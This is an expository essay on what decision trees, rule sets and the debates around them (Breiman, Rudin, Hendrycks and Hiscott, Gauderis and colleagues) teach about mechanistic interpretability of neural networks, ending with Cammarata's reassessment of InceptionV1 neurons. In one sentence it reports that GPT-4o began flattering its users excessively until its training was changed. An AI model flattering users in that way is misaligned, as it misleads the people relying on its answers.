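# What readable decision trees and rule sets teach about interpreting neural networks

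## What decision trees, rule sets and neural circuits are

A decision tree assigns cases to classes through a series of human-readable tests. A rule set does the same with statements of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". Both are symbolic models, meaning they are written as explicit tests and conclusions. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large array of numbers, and nobody can tell from looking at them why a given input leads to a given output. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the internal computations that produce it. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the field's aim as a complete specification of the computation, "potentially in a format as explicit as pseudocode".

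A decision tree is already in an explicit format. Researchers have worked with trees and rules since the 1980s, leaving a record of how much this format helped their understanding. Few have compared that record with the work on neural networks. The philosopher Tim Räz comes close in *ML interpretability* (2024). He examines linear models and decision trees because, he argues, nobody can make deep networks more interpretable without first being clear about what interpretability is.

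### Trees, lists and rule sets

A hypothetical lender approves or rejects loans based on three yes-or-no facts: whether the applicant has a job, whether they have an unpaid debt, and whether they have savings. A small decision tree can represent its policy.

- Job?
  - No. Savings?
    - Yes: approve.
    - No: refuse.
  - Yes. Unpaid debt?
    - No: approve.
    - Yes. Savings?
      - Yes: approve.
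      - No: refuse.

To classify an applicant, one starts at the top of the tree and follows the matching branches down to a leaf, which gives the decision. In the formal definition for yes-or-no data in *Learning Decision Lists* (Rivest, 1987), each internal node is labeled with a variable, each leaf is labeled with a 0 or a 1, and each case follows exactly one path from root to leaf. The depth of a tree is the length of its longest path, so the applicant tree has a depth of three.

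Each path is also a rule, so the tree yields five of them, one per leaf. The leftmost path gives "no job and savings: approve". That rule is correct and slightly misleading, because it makes unemployment look like part of the reason. In fact anyone with savings gets a loan. A shorter rule set covers the same policy:

- Savings: approve.
- Job and no unpaid debt: approve.
- No rule applies: refuse.

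The order of the first two rules doesn't matter, because an applicant who satisfies both gets the same result from each. Rules learned from data can overlap and give different results, and then the designer has to add a way to choose between them, such as a vote. Rivest uses the term prime implicant for a set of conditions that guarantees a positive result, but would not if any condition were removed. Here the prime implicants are "savings" and "job and no unpaid debt". The related idea for a single case is a sufficient reason, which is a minimal set of input values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other inputs are. For an unemployed applicant with savings, the sufficient reason is the savings alone, although the path through the tree also tests for a job.

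A decision list puts the rules in a fixed order, and the first one that matches decides.

1. If the applicant has savings, approve.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant has no job, refuse.
3. Otherwise, if the applicant has an unpaid debt, refuse.
4. Otherwise, approve.

Rivest describes such a list as a general pattern with exceptions, where the exceptions come early. He also proved that any tree has an equivalent list whose rules need no more conditions than the tree has levels. The list has one rule for each leaf that outputs yes, and its last line outputs no. However, a line in a list can be false when read by itself, as line 2 is for every unemployed applicant with savings. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) cites an argument by Lakkaraju and colleagues that unordered sets are more interpretable than lists because a reader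 can take each rule separately.

The tree, the rule set and the list give the same decision for all eight possible applicants. The tree has five leaves, the rule set has two rules and a default, and the list has four lines. A count like this is a size proxy when it is used instead of measuring understanding. Here it depends at least as much on the notation as on the policy.

### Why readability mattered, and how it lost ground

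In 1983 Ryszard Michalski, a pioneer of rule learning, proposed what he called the comprehensibility postulate, which Alonso, Castiello and Mencar quote in *Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems*. According to the postulate, the results of computer induction should be symbolic descriptions "semantically and structurally similar to those a human expert might produce", and their components should be single "chunks" of information that a person can interpret directly in natural language. A model could have components that are each easy to interpret and still, as a whole, not resemble a description an expert might produce.

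There was also a practical motive, because builders of expert systems, which gave advice from stored rules, hoped to learn those rules from examples. B. P. Bloomfield had doubts about this. In *Some comments on rule induction*, Bratko and Michie took him to imply that handwritten rules are somehow more dependable, even where an expert finds them hard to write.

Programs did not always produce the kind of descriptions Michalski asked for. Duch, Setiono and Zurada (2004) write that early machine learning aimed at rules like those of a human expert, but that this was not always feasible. *Machine Learning, Clustering, and Polymorphy* describes a small test with drawings of trains. Michalski's clustering program had divided the trains into two groups with short logical descriptions, one of them being trains with a short car and a closed top. None of the 13 participants sorted the trains into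 those groups. The result is only suggestive, because the test used so few people and one set of drawings. It also bears on whether people would arrive at such a description themselves, not on whether they could use it once they were shown it.

Meanwhile, researchers came to focus on accuracy. In the 1980s Donald Michie judged machine learning by both its predictive accuracy and the comprehensibility of what the program had learned. According to Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, later definitions kept only accuracy, because researchers could easily measure it and had no comparable measure for comprehensibility. Even people who still used rules made this shift. According to Alonso and colleagues, designers of fuzzy systems, whose rules use graded terms such as "warm", wrote their rules by hand until about 1990 and took readability for granted. In the following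 decade they learned the rules from data instead, which produced accurate systems with extremely complicated rules.

Leo Breiman (2001), who helped invent a standard method for growing decision trees, gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. A random forest grows perhaps a hundred trees, with some randomness in each, and combines their votes. On a letter-recognition task, the forest's error was 3.4 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for a single tree, but on a diabetes data set the difference was much smaller, 24.2 against 25.3 per cent. Anyone can still read the tests in each tree of a forest, but the combined vote is hard to interpret. Breiman advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the predictor works, and research on neural networks has largely followed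 that order.

### Neurons, features and circuits

A neuron in an artificial network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. The lender's policy needs only one such neuron. Write 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let

n = ReLU(job − debt)

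score = savings + n

with approval whenever the score is at least 1. The neuron's value n is 1 for applicants who have a job and no debt, and 0 for everyone else. Its activity therefore represents a property of the input, "employed and free of debt", and a property that a network represents in this way is a feature. A circuit is a set of connected network parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Here it consists of the neuron and the weights that link it to job, debt and score.

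An experimenter can check this reading with an intervention, which means changing or removing an internal part to see how the output changes. If the experimenter holds n at 0 for every applicant, people with savings still get their loans, but an employed, debt-free applicant without savings is now refused. So the network uses the neuron as the reading describes. Observing the neuron without changing it would not have shown this. Bereska and Gavves make the same point about probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to detect some property in a network's activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it.

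Large networks are seldom this tidy. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that responds both to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars. The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation: networks store more features than they have neurons by letting features share neurons. To show how this could work, the two authors present a toy network, first studied by Elhage and colleagues, that squeezes five features into two internal numbers and then tries to recover all five:

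h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x lists the five features, h holds the two internal numbers, and x′ is the reconstruction. Each column of W represents one feature as an arrow in the plane, and b adds a constant to each output. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features.

Suppose the five arrows point in evenly spaced directions, 72 degrees apart, each about 1.2 long, and every constant in b is about −0.45. When only feature 1 is on, its two neighbours each receive a false signal of 0.45, which the constants cancel, so the output is 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the rest. When features 1 and 3 are both on, their arrows add up to one that points exactly along feature 2. The output is then about 0.45 for feature 2, which is off, and 0 for everything else, including features 1 and 3. This arrangement is useful only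 if features rarely occur together, and the toy network does store more features as they become rarer.

To undo this compression, researchers can train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a model's activity as a few active features out of many. For the toy network, it would turn the two internal numbers into a list of five, mostly zeros, from which it could rebuild the original two. Researchers then study the entries of the list instead of the neurons. Some entries may not correspond to any idea people already have. Bereska and Gavves call the notion of a feature "central yet elusive" and cite work by Engels and colleagues, who found days of the week laid out in a circle inside language models, a shape that no single direction can capture.

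### What can be good about an explanation

A tree, a rule or a circuit diagram may be good in one respect and poor in another, and several disputes about interpretability depend on which respect the speaker has in mind. Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish three such respects.

By one definition, a model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases. This definition is adapted from Muggleton and colleagues, whose version is stricter in one way. Their participants study a program briefly and then classify new cases without looking at it again, so the result also depends on memory. Muggleton and colleagues also recorded whether people could give a learned concept its proper name. This is a separate ability, because someone can apply a rule about the parent of a parent correctly every time without noticing that it defines a grandparent.

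One model is more justifiable than another if it violates fewer constraints from the user's prior knowledge. Fürnkranz and colleagues imagine a model that predicts the temperature will rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones. A child could apply this model without error, but it conflicts with what people know about weather.

Plausibility is the likelihood that a person will accept the explanation as convincing. An explanation can have the other two properties and still lack this one. For example, one learned rule about the quality of living in cities predicted a high quality for any city that had hosted the Summer Olympics, and people rated it well. Another predicted the same for cities with at least one record made there and at least 22 companies or organisations, and people rated it poorly. Both rules are easy to apply and neither contradicts common knowledge. People also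 gave a high rating to a rule that assigned a low quality of living to African capitals, so they can accept a sweeping generalisation. Fürnkranz and colleagues treat justifiability as a precondition of plausibility. This is reasonable if justifiability is judged against the user's own knowledge, but a layman may well accept an explanation that a specialist would reject.

None of the three measures faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches the computation the model performs. Suppose the invented lender uses the decision list, and an applicant has no job, no savings and an unpaid debt. The list refuses the applicant at line 2 for having no job, and never checks the debt. "We refused you because of your debt" would sound convincing, but it would be false, and paying off the debt would not help. An explanation can also be faithful but unconvincing. "The temperature will rise because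 today is the 3rd" describes exactly how the odd-day weather model reaches its forecast, but no one would find it persuasive. Nor does faithfulness guarantee comprehensibility. A printout of all hundred trees in a random forest is a complete account of the model, but Breiman called tracing a prediction through them "a Herculean task".

Fidelity is how often a simpler stand-in model gives the same outputs as the model it explains. If the stand-in for the lender's policy is "approve whoever has savings", it agrees with the real policy on seven of the eight possible applicants. The exception is the employed, debt-free applicant without savings, so fidelity is low if most real applicants are like that. Fidelity therefore depends on which cases one counts. Even a stand-in with perfect fidelity may not be faithful to how the model works. The lender's tree and list agree on every applicant, but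 the tree checks employment first and the list checks savings first, so the tree misdescribes the steps the list follows. Räz similarly distinguishes understanding the function a model computes from understanding its inner workings, and concentrates on the function, whereas the goal of mechanistic interpretability is to understand the inner workings.

Räz also treats whether a model captures anything in the world as a separate question, and readable models can mislead people about it. In the late 1970s Breiman grew a tree to study delays in Colorado's criminal courts and presented it to the state's judges. One split singled out District N as slow. As he left, he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." Breiman told the story to show how easily people understand a tree. It also shows a judge accepting a model because it matched what he already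 believed. In the same paper, Breiman reports that removing a random 2 or 3 per cent of the training data could give him a quite different tree with almost the same error. A split that confirms a suspicion may therefore depend partly on which cases happened to be in the training data.

Three claims about this history matter for neural networks. The first is that readable parts did not add up to an understood model. If so, a network whose features all have sensible labels might remain as obscure as a forest of sensible trees. The second is that size failed as a measure of understanding, which would cast doubt on counts of active features as well as counts of leaves. The third is that people mistook plausible explanations for faithful descriptions of what a model does. Applying these claims to circuits is an inference, since neither Breiman nor Fürnkranz and colleagues drew conclusions about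 circuits, and it may fail even where the history is right.

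## Two arguments against reverse-engineering neural networks

Some people who want to understand neural networks think reverse-engineering them is the wrong approach. In the AI Frontiers essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that a large network is too complex for a part-by-part explanation that a person could use. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that explanations added after training are unreliable, and that people should make important decisions with models they can read from the start.

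### A terabyte of weights and a paragraph of explanation

The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone can write an explanation around a billion times smaller than the model. If it were possible, they add, the model itself could probably be much smaller, and nobody would have needed such a complex system. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether a picture contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

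They also object that a short explanation, which summarizes a model's main features, leaves out the cases that no simple rule gets right. In their view, much of the model's complexity deals with those cases, and risks often arise there.

Hendrycks and Hiscott want AI researchers to start from higher-level patterns, as scientists often do with other complex systems. Meteorologists forecast the weather without tracing every molecule, and most psychologists explain a person's behaviour without going neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that go with a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress those patterns. As support, they point out that models often keep most of their overall behaviour after researchers remove entire layers. They take this to mean that researchers can learn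 less from single components than from how those components are organised.

The essay supports the theory with examples of disappointing results, including saliency maps and a neuron in the language model BERT whose apparent meaning did not hold on new data. DeepMind researchers also spent months studying how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, performed one task. They found a group of components that seemed responsible, but these did less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from a decade of such work "roughly nonexistent" and recommend spending less on it.

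### One decision or the whole model

The argument from size assumes that an explanation has to cover the whole model. This is false for decision trees. Lipton (2016) had already pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a tree's total size can grow much faster than the path from its root to a leaf. A full tree with 20 levels of tests has 1,048,576 leaves, too many for a person to take in, but following a single case through it takes only 20 steps.

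Rudin gives an example with rules. Suppose a lender refuses a loan if any of these descriptions fits the applicant:

- a short credit history and at least one bad past trade;
- at least four bad past trades;
- at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades.

Even if the lender had hundreds of such rules, a refused applicant would need to see only one that applied. Rudin assumes here that the lender has to justify only refusals. Justifying an approval means showing that none of the rules applied, which generally requires checking them all. These three rules have a shortcut, since an applicant with no bad trades and no recent delinquency can't be refused under any of them, but hundreds of unrelated rules may not have one.

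Many safety claims concern a single event, such as "The model gave this answer because of that instruction." A short account of that event can support such a claim, but it can't support "The model never reveals a password," which covers every possible input. The size argument is therefore much weaker against explanations of particular behaviours than against a guarantee about everything a model might do.

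A prediction from the large tree uses only 20 of its tests, whereas nearly every weight in a standard network takes part in every prediction. A short explanation of one of the network's behaviours is therefore possible only if most weights make little difference to that behaviour. Researchers can check this for individual behaviours by intervening on the network, but they can't infer it from the network's size.

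Contrary to the further claim, an explanation can be short and correct without implying a smaller model, because it can rely on what the reader already knows. "It has a head and legs and is standing on the pavement" is enough to explain why a picture shows a pedestrian, because people can recognise heads and legs. A program has to compute them from pixels, which may take millions of weights. The quality of the explanation depends on whether the network computes something like "head" and "legs", and Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that this is an assumption.

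### Rare cases and higher-level patterns

A shorter description can still cover every case. The lender's five-leaf tree in the previous section and its two-rule equivalent give the same decision for all eight applicants. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for restructuring a network into simpler parts without changing the function it computes, though the result may still be too long to read.

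The objection is stronger against approximate stand-ins. Suppose a stand-in agrees with a model on 99.9 per cent of inputs, and the model does something dangerous on one input in a million. The stand-in disagrees with the model on a thousand inputs in every million, so it could miss every dangerous case and still agree 99.9 per cent of the time. There is some evidence that stand-ins are fragile in practice. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that rewording a sentence can change most of the features a readable stand-in network displays, and that retraining can bring the stand-in closer to the model.

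Representation engineering faces the same difficulty. A single pattern for "honesty" is a very coarse summary of a model, and it could miss rare cases just as a circuit diagram could. Hendrycks and Hiscott might answer that they want to control models and test the results, and that this doesn't require a full explanation. But then the difficulty is in designing tests that find the rare cases.

It is also doubtful that starting from higher-level patterns is an alternative to mechanistic explanation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that biologists explain things by mechanisms at several levels, from ecosystems and organs down to molecules, and that no level is more mechanistic than the others. An explanation usually starts from one phenomenon and goes only as deep as the question requires. Williams and colleagues conclude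 that researchers can dismiss the charge of reductionism, which they attribute to Hendrycks and Hiscott. On this view, a meteorologist who explains a storm by air pressure and moisture is giving a mechanism, and so is a researcher who explains an answer by a pattern across thousands of neurons. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find patterns of that kind too, so the two camps are closer in method than the essay suggests.

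The comparison with complex systems can also support the opposite conclusion. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, agree that a divide-and-conquer approach to explaining AI fails to show how a system works as a whole, and that safety requires this understanding, but they recommend mechanistic interpretability as the remedy.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, disputes part of the argument about the field's disappointing record. He lists cases in which studying the insides of networks led to better networks, starting with an image classifier from 2013. He also argues that networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people designed and built them and they are closed and deterministic. That is a reason to try, but it doesn't show that the explanations will be short. He concedes a good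 deal on safety. When GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, circuit analysis played no part. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still found it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the serious failures that other methods handle badly.

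### Readability does not come with the type of model

Lipton argued in 2016 that "neither linear models, rule-based systems, nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable." A deep enough tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even if networks are too large to explain, then, using trees or rules instead may not make the model easier to understand.

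He reached this conclusion by separating several things people had meant by transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The tree with a million leaves is decomposable, since each test may be as simple as "blood pressure over 150", but nobody can consider the whole tree at once.

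Decomposability can also fail in a small model. A linear model is easy to follow because it only multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, but to match a network's accuracy it may need inputs that specialists have processed so heavily that they no longer mean much to a reader. Lipton and his co-authors found this trade-off between accuracy and readable inputs in medical data. The weights can also mislead. Vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency.

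Räz accepts the main point but concludes, more mildly, that interpretability comes in degrees and falls as the number of inputs rises, whatever the type of model. Someone can understand how linear models work in general and still lose track of one with thousands of inputs. Current practice fits this view. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of readable models, counts ordinary decision trees as simulatable only when their depth is limited. So the case for trees and rules depends on whether small ones are accurate enough.

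### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin's argument begins with an objection to explanations, by which she means second models that imitate most of the behaviour of a model nobody can read. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, because a perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary. If the imitation agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the people who receive them can't tell which.

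An imitation can also match a model's outputs for the wrong reasons. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, so an imitation that uses race could match COMPAS closely even if COMPAS never used race. In the previous section's terms, the imitation would have high fidelity but poor faithfulness.

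Rudin sets a three-rule list against COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences;
- anyone with more than three prior offences;

and no arrest for everybody else. On data from Broward County, Florida, it had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. The extra questions have a cost of their own. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of the answers, independently of one another, about 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one error.

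This example shows that a long questionnaire was unnecessary, but it doesn't compare three rules with a neural network. Experts, not a learning algorithm, designed COMPAS, and it is unreadable mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin herself thinks it would count as interpretable if the company published it.

Her claim that explanations must be wrong also depends on her definition. The rule "Anyone with savings gets a loan" is exactly true of the lender in the previous section. It fully explains why an applicant with savings is approved, and it is much shorter than the lender's tree. Her argument doesn't cover this rule because it describes part of the model and isn't a substitute for the whole. A circuit diagram can also be exact about part of a network, if experiments confirm it. But her warning applies directly when researchers read their features off a replacement network that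 only approximates the original.

### Why a simple model may be among many good ones

Breiman believed that accuracy generally requires complex models. He also observed that many different models often predict about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Rudin thinks this effect undermines Breiman's belief about complexity.

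Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set of good models as

R = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

Here F is the class of models being considered, L(f) is the error of model f on the training data, f* is the model with the lowest error, and θ is the extra error we accept. If the best model is wrong on 27 per cent of cases and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong on at most 28 per cent.

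Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, explain why a large set of good models should contain simple ones. They treat models as points in a space, where models that behave alike are close together, and assume that every complex model has a simple one within some distance δ. If the set of good models has room for four separate balls of radius δ, each ball contains a simple model, because the model at its centre has a simple one within δ. Every model in the balls is good, so the set contains at least four simple models. The conclusion depends on the set being large enough to hold such balls and on simple models being able to approximate complex ones.

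The set of good models tends to be large when outcomes are noisy, that is, when the inputs don't fully determine them. Two borrowers with identical records may behave differently because one falls ill. Noise leads complex models to fit accidents in the training data and do worse on new cases, so the analyst has to use a simpler class of models. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) shows on 19 data sets that simpler classes contain a larger share of good models. Semenova and colleagues saw a related pattern in all 52 data sets they tried. As they allowed more complex models, the lowest training error fell and then levelled off, while the share of good models shrank.

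The credit-scoring company FICO released a credit data set with 23 inputs for a competition in which entrants had to build an unreadable model and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues compared seven methods on this data. Accuracy ranged from 69.7 per cent for a random forest to 73.8 per cent for a readable model made of small scorecards. An eight-layer neural network reached 72.2 per cent. Most of these differences are within the variation between test samples. A decision tree with seven leaves reached about 72 per cent, and a modern algorithm found it in 8.1 seconds.

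This directly answers Breiman's B for the predictions of trees. Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman was grading the trees his own 1984 method could find, and that this method never searched for the best tree overall. She also disagrees with him about what it means that removing a little of the data gave him a quite different tree. To her, this instability suggests that there are many good trees, from which an expert can choose the one that makes most sense. Having that choice helps someone who needs a usable predictor, but is less reassuring for someone who hopes to learn from the tree why people default.

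The good models in the credit example also work differently from one another. Scrambling one input, an outside estimate of risk, raised the error measure of the boosted trees by 18 per cent and that of the scorecard model by only 1 per cent. Someone who studies the seven-leaf tree therefore learns a good way to predict defaults but almost nothing about how the eight-layer network predicts them. The argument from many good models is a reason to replace an unreadable model where a good readable one exists, but it doesn't explain how the unreadable model works.

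### From loan tables to language

Rudin limits the argument to noisy problems, usually with tabular data whose columns are already meaningful. She treats vision and language as problems without noise, because a picture of a chair always contains a chair, and she accepts that enormously complex networks dominate in those areas.

Whether language is free of noise is debatable. Developers train language models largely to predict the next word, and many words could follow "she opened the", so by Rudin's definition the problem is noisy. Yet nobody has found a small tree or rule set that writes text nearly as well as a language model. The other assumption, that a simple model lies close to every complex one, seems to fail for text, though trees about five levels deep can often satisfy it for tables of loans or medical records.

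Rudin suggests building readable steps into networks for complex domains. She describes an image classifier that compares parts of a bird photograph with parts of training photographs, such as a typical head or throat, and adds up the similarities to name the species. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks from which her colleagues derived it. The comparisons are part of the computation, so they cannot be an invented justification. However, the network layers that learn what counts as similar are as hard to read as before. Lipton's point about inputs applies here, since the final sum is easy to follow but the similarities it adds up are not. Some researchers try to make more of the network readable by training it with few connections.

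### Where the two views conflict

Hendrycks and Hiscott cite Breiman's 2001 paper in support of complexity, and Rudin wrote her 2025 essay to correct it. But Rudin and colleagues agree with Hendrycks and Hiscott that anyone who approximates a complex model already in use will generally have to trade simplicity against fit, because they must describe that particular model and can't choose among many good ones.

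The two arguments differ on what to expect before anyone has chosen a model. Hendrycks and Hiscott reason that if a short description of a large model's behaviour existed, the large model would have been unnecessary, which they find implausible. Rudin finds that many large models are unnecessary. On the credit data, a decision tree with seven leaves performed as well as a neural network with eight layers. Each side is persuasive about its own examples, which are loan records for Rudin and frontier language models for Hendrycks and Hiscott, but neither set of examples refutes the other.

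People increasingly hand important decisions to language models. Rudin has proposed that the law forbid unreadable models wherever a readable one performs as well. A court or a bank can often comply when the inputs are a few dozen facts. But no readable model can read a long letter of appeal as well as a language model, so the rule would not apply to that task. Rudin and colleagues also allow exceptions where there is no practical way to build an interpretable model. A bank could use a language model to extract the facts from the letter and a short rule list to make the decision. The applicant could then check the rules, but would still depend on the language model reading the letter correctly.

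## The argument that networks can be understood part by part

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives the philosophical case for hoping that people can understand a language model by explaining its parts one at a time and then combining the explanations.

### Explanations that are already in the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast what they call the Explanatory View with treating a trained network as an oracle, whose answers we believe only because earlier ones were usually right. On the Explanatory View, a network that does well on new data has picked up regularities from its training data and stored them as internal structure. The steps from input to output therefore already explain the output, although nobody has put the explanation into words. They call the idealised form of this explanation an ur-explanation, and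 they think researchers should extract it instead of making up a story that happens to fit.

This means an explanation can be right or wrong. By their definition, an explanation is explanatorily faithful to a model, over some set of data, to the extent that its intermediate values at each layer closely match the model's. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the outputs agree, so it amounts to fidelity.

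The lender's network computes its score as savings + n, where the neuron's value is n = ReLU(job − debt). Suppose a researcher believes that the neuron instead computes m = ReLU(job − debt − savings), which is 1 only for applicants with a job, no debt and no savings. Both formulas lead to the same decision for all eight possible applicants, so checking the decisions can't show which formula is right. They differ only for the applicant with a job, savings and no debt, for whom n is 1 and m is 0. This difference matters when someone edits the network. If the lender cuts the link from savings to the score, this applicant still gets a loan, but the researcher would wrongly predict a refusal.

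Researchers can make such comparisons because they can read every value in a network exactly and repeat every experiment. Ayonrinde and Jaburi liken this to being a physicist who can measure and move each atom at will. They also admit that this access has achieved little so far, because researchers know formally what each part does but still don't understand the system. In their view, the variables that matter are generally features, not neurons or weights, and researchers have to propose features and then look for them, as physicists did with subatomic particles.

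A faithful explanation isn't necessarily useful. A complete copy of the network would match every intermediate value but explain nothing to a person. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore need another assumption, that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, present it as a conjecture, and argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it. Hendrycks and Hiscott reject a similar claim. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that a network may have memorised some answers or may rely on faulty heuristics. The extracted explanation would then be true but reveal little about how the network generalises. They reply that researchers have found at least some networks that learned genuine algorithms.

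### When the explanations of parts add up

Researchers usually take a network apart, describe the parts and then test the descriptions. Gauderis and colleagues point out that the later steps depend on the first. They propose that the explanations of the parts, combined in the way the model's structure connects those parts, should have to agree with the explanation one would give from watching the model's behaviour.

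Suppose a network uses two parts to calculate the price of posting a parcel. Part A doubles the weight in kilograms, and part B adds 3. A researcher describes A as "charges 2 euros a kilogram" and B as "adds a fixed fee of 3 euros". For a 4-kilogram parcel, the first description gives 8 euros and the second brings the total to 11. Someone who only records weights and prices also finds that the parcel costs 11 euros, so the two accounts agree. If the researcher had described the fee as 5 euros, the total would have been 13, and the mismatch would have exposed the mistake.

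However, another researcher could describe A as "doubles the weight and adds 3" and B as "passes the number on unchanged", and get the right total for every parcel even though both descriptions are wrong. Gauderis and colleagues therefore also require each description to be detailed enough to reconstruct what the part does. This excludes empty descriptions such as "a mathematical function", which is true of any part but too vague to rebuild it from.

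Descriptions of real networks will be approximate, and Gauderis and colleagues allow each one an error up to a tolerance that the user sets. Exact descriptions combine into an exact result, but when the descriptions are only close, the error in the result depends on how later parts change the earlier errors. Suppose A really multiplies the weight by 2.1. For the 4-kilogram parcel, the description is out by 0.4, and so is the final price. If B multiplied by ten instead of adding 3, the price would be out by 4. An error that grows by a tenth at each of 50 later parts ends up about 117 times as large. A tolerance that looks strict for a single part may therefore be far too loose for a deep network.

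Gauderis and colleagues concede that if researchers take the model apart in the wrong way, "even perfectly described parts will not add up". Imagine that the parcel network does its doubling with two neurons,

p = weight + distance

q = weight − distance

and then adds them. A researcher who studies p finds that it is high for heavy parcels and for parcels going a long way. A researcher who studies q finds that it is high for heavy parcels going somewhere near. Both findings are correct, and together they suggest that distance affects the price. In fact distance cancels out, because p + q is twice the weight. A reader who has both formulas can see this at once. With thousands of neurons and a verbal description of each, nobody would. The remedy is to restructure the network so that one part does the doubling and distance disappears from the account. The natural-looking divisions of a network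 may not be the right ones either. Gauderis and colleagues note that some circuits run across several layers, and that a designer can often spread one computation over more layers or squeeze it into fewer.

The compositional requirement responds to Kästner and Crook's complaint about divide-and-conquer explanations by ruling out any set of local explanations that doesn't reproduce the behaviour of the whole. It doesn't ensure that a person can follow the combined explanation. Gauderis and colleagues consider decision trees and linear models completely interpretable because people can explain every component directly. By that standard, the tree with a million leaves is completely interpretable too. Among faithful explanations, Gauderis and colleagues prefer the one with the shortest description, which helps only if shorter explanations are easier to understand.

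### The neurons of InceptionV1

This is useful in practice only if real networks divide into parts that people can describe. Many researchers had given up on neurons as those parts because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, which superposition could explain. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that he and others misread the evidence, though he calls this a "working hypothesis". He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and was previously at OpenAI. He helped produce some of the findings he now rejects.

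Cammarata's main subject is InceptionV1, an image-recognition network on which researchers studying circuits did much of their early work. It contains the neuron that responds to both cats and cars, which became a standard illustration of how tangled networks are. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now says that the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. This reading can be tested by checking whether the neuron also responds to a V in pictures of other things. If the reading holds up, the neuron has one describable function, though a modest one, since later neurons still need other evidence to distinguish a cat's V from a car's.

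Cammarata also re-examined a circuit that he and Chris Olah had found in 2019, in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover, and they presented the circuit as the original example of superposition. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. This is a good reason to discard the example, since information that nothing uses plays no part in the computation. He also knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. Neither point rules out superposition elsewhere. The toy network shows that superposition is possible, so the dispute is about how often it occurs in large networks.

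The last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed the hardest to understand, with almost no neurons that researchers could interpret. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and weak tools, which made them look even less coherent. He trained a version with newer design changes meant to help deep layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

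He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smallest networks covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one has separate neurons for particular kinds. If lack of room forced neurons to respond to unrelated concepts, the smallest networks should have had the most neurons that did so, but he did not find this.

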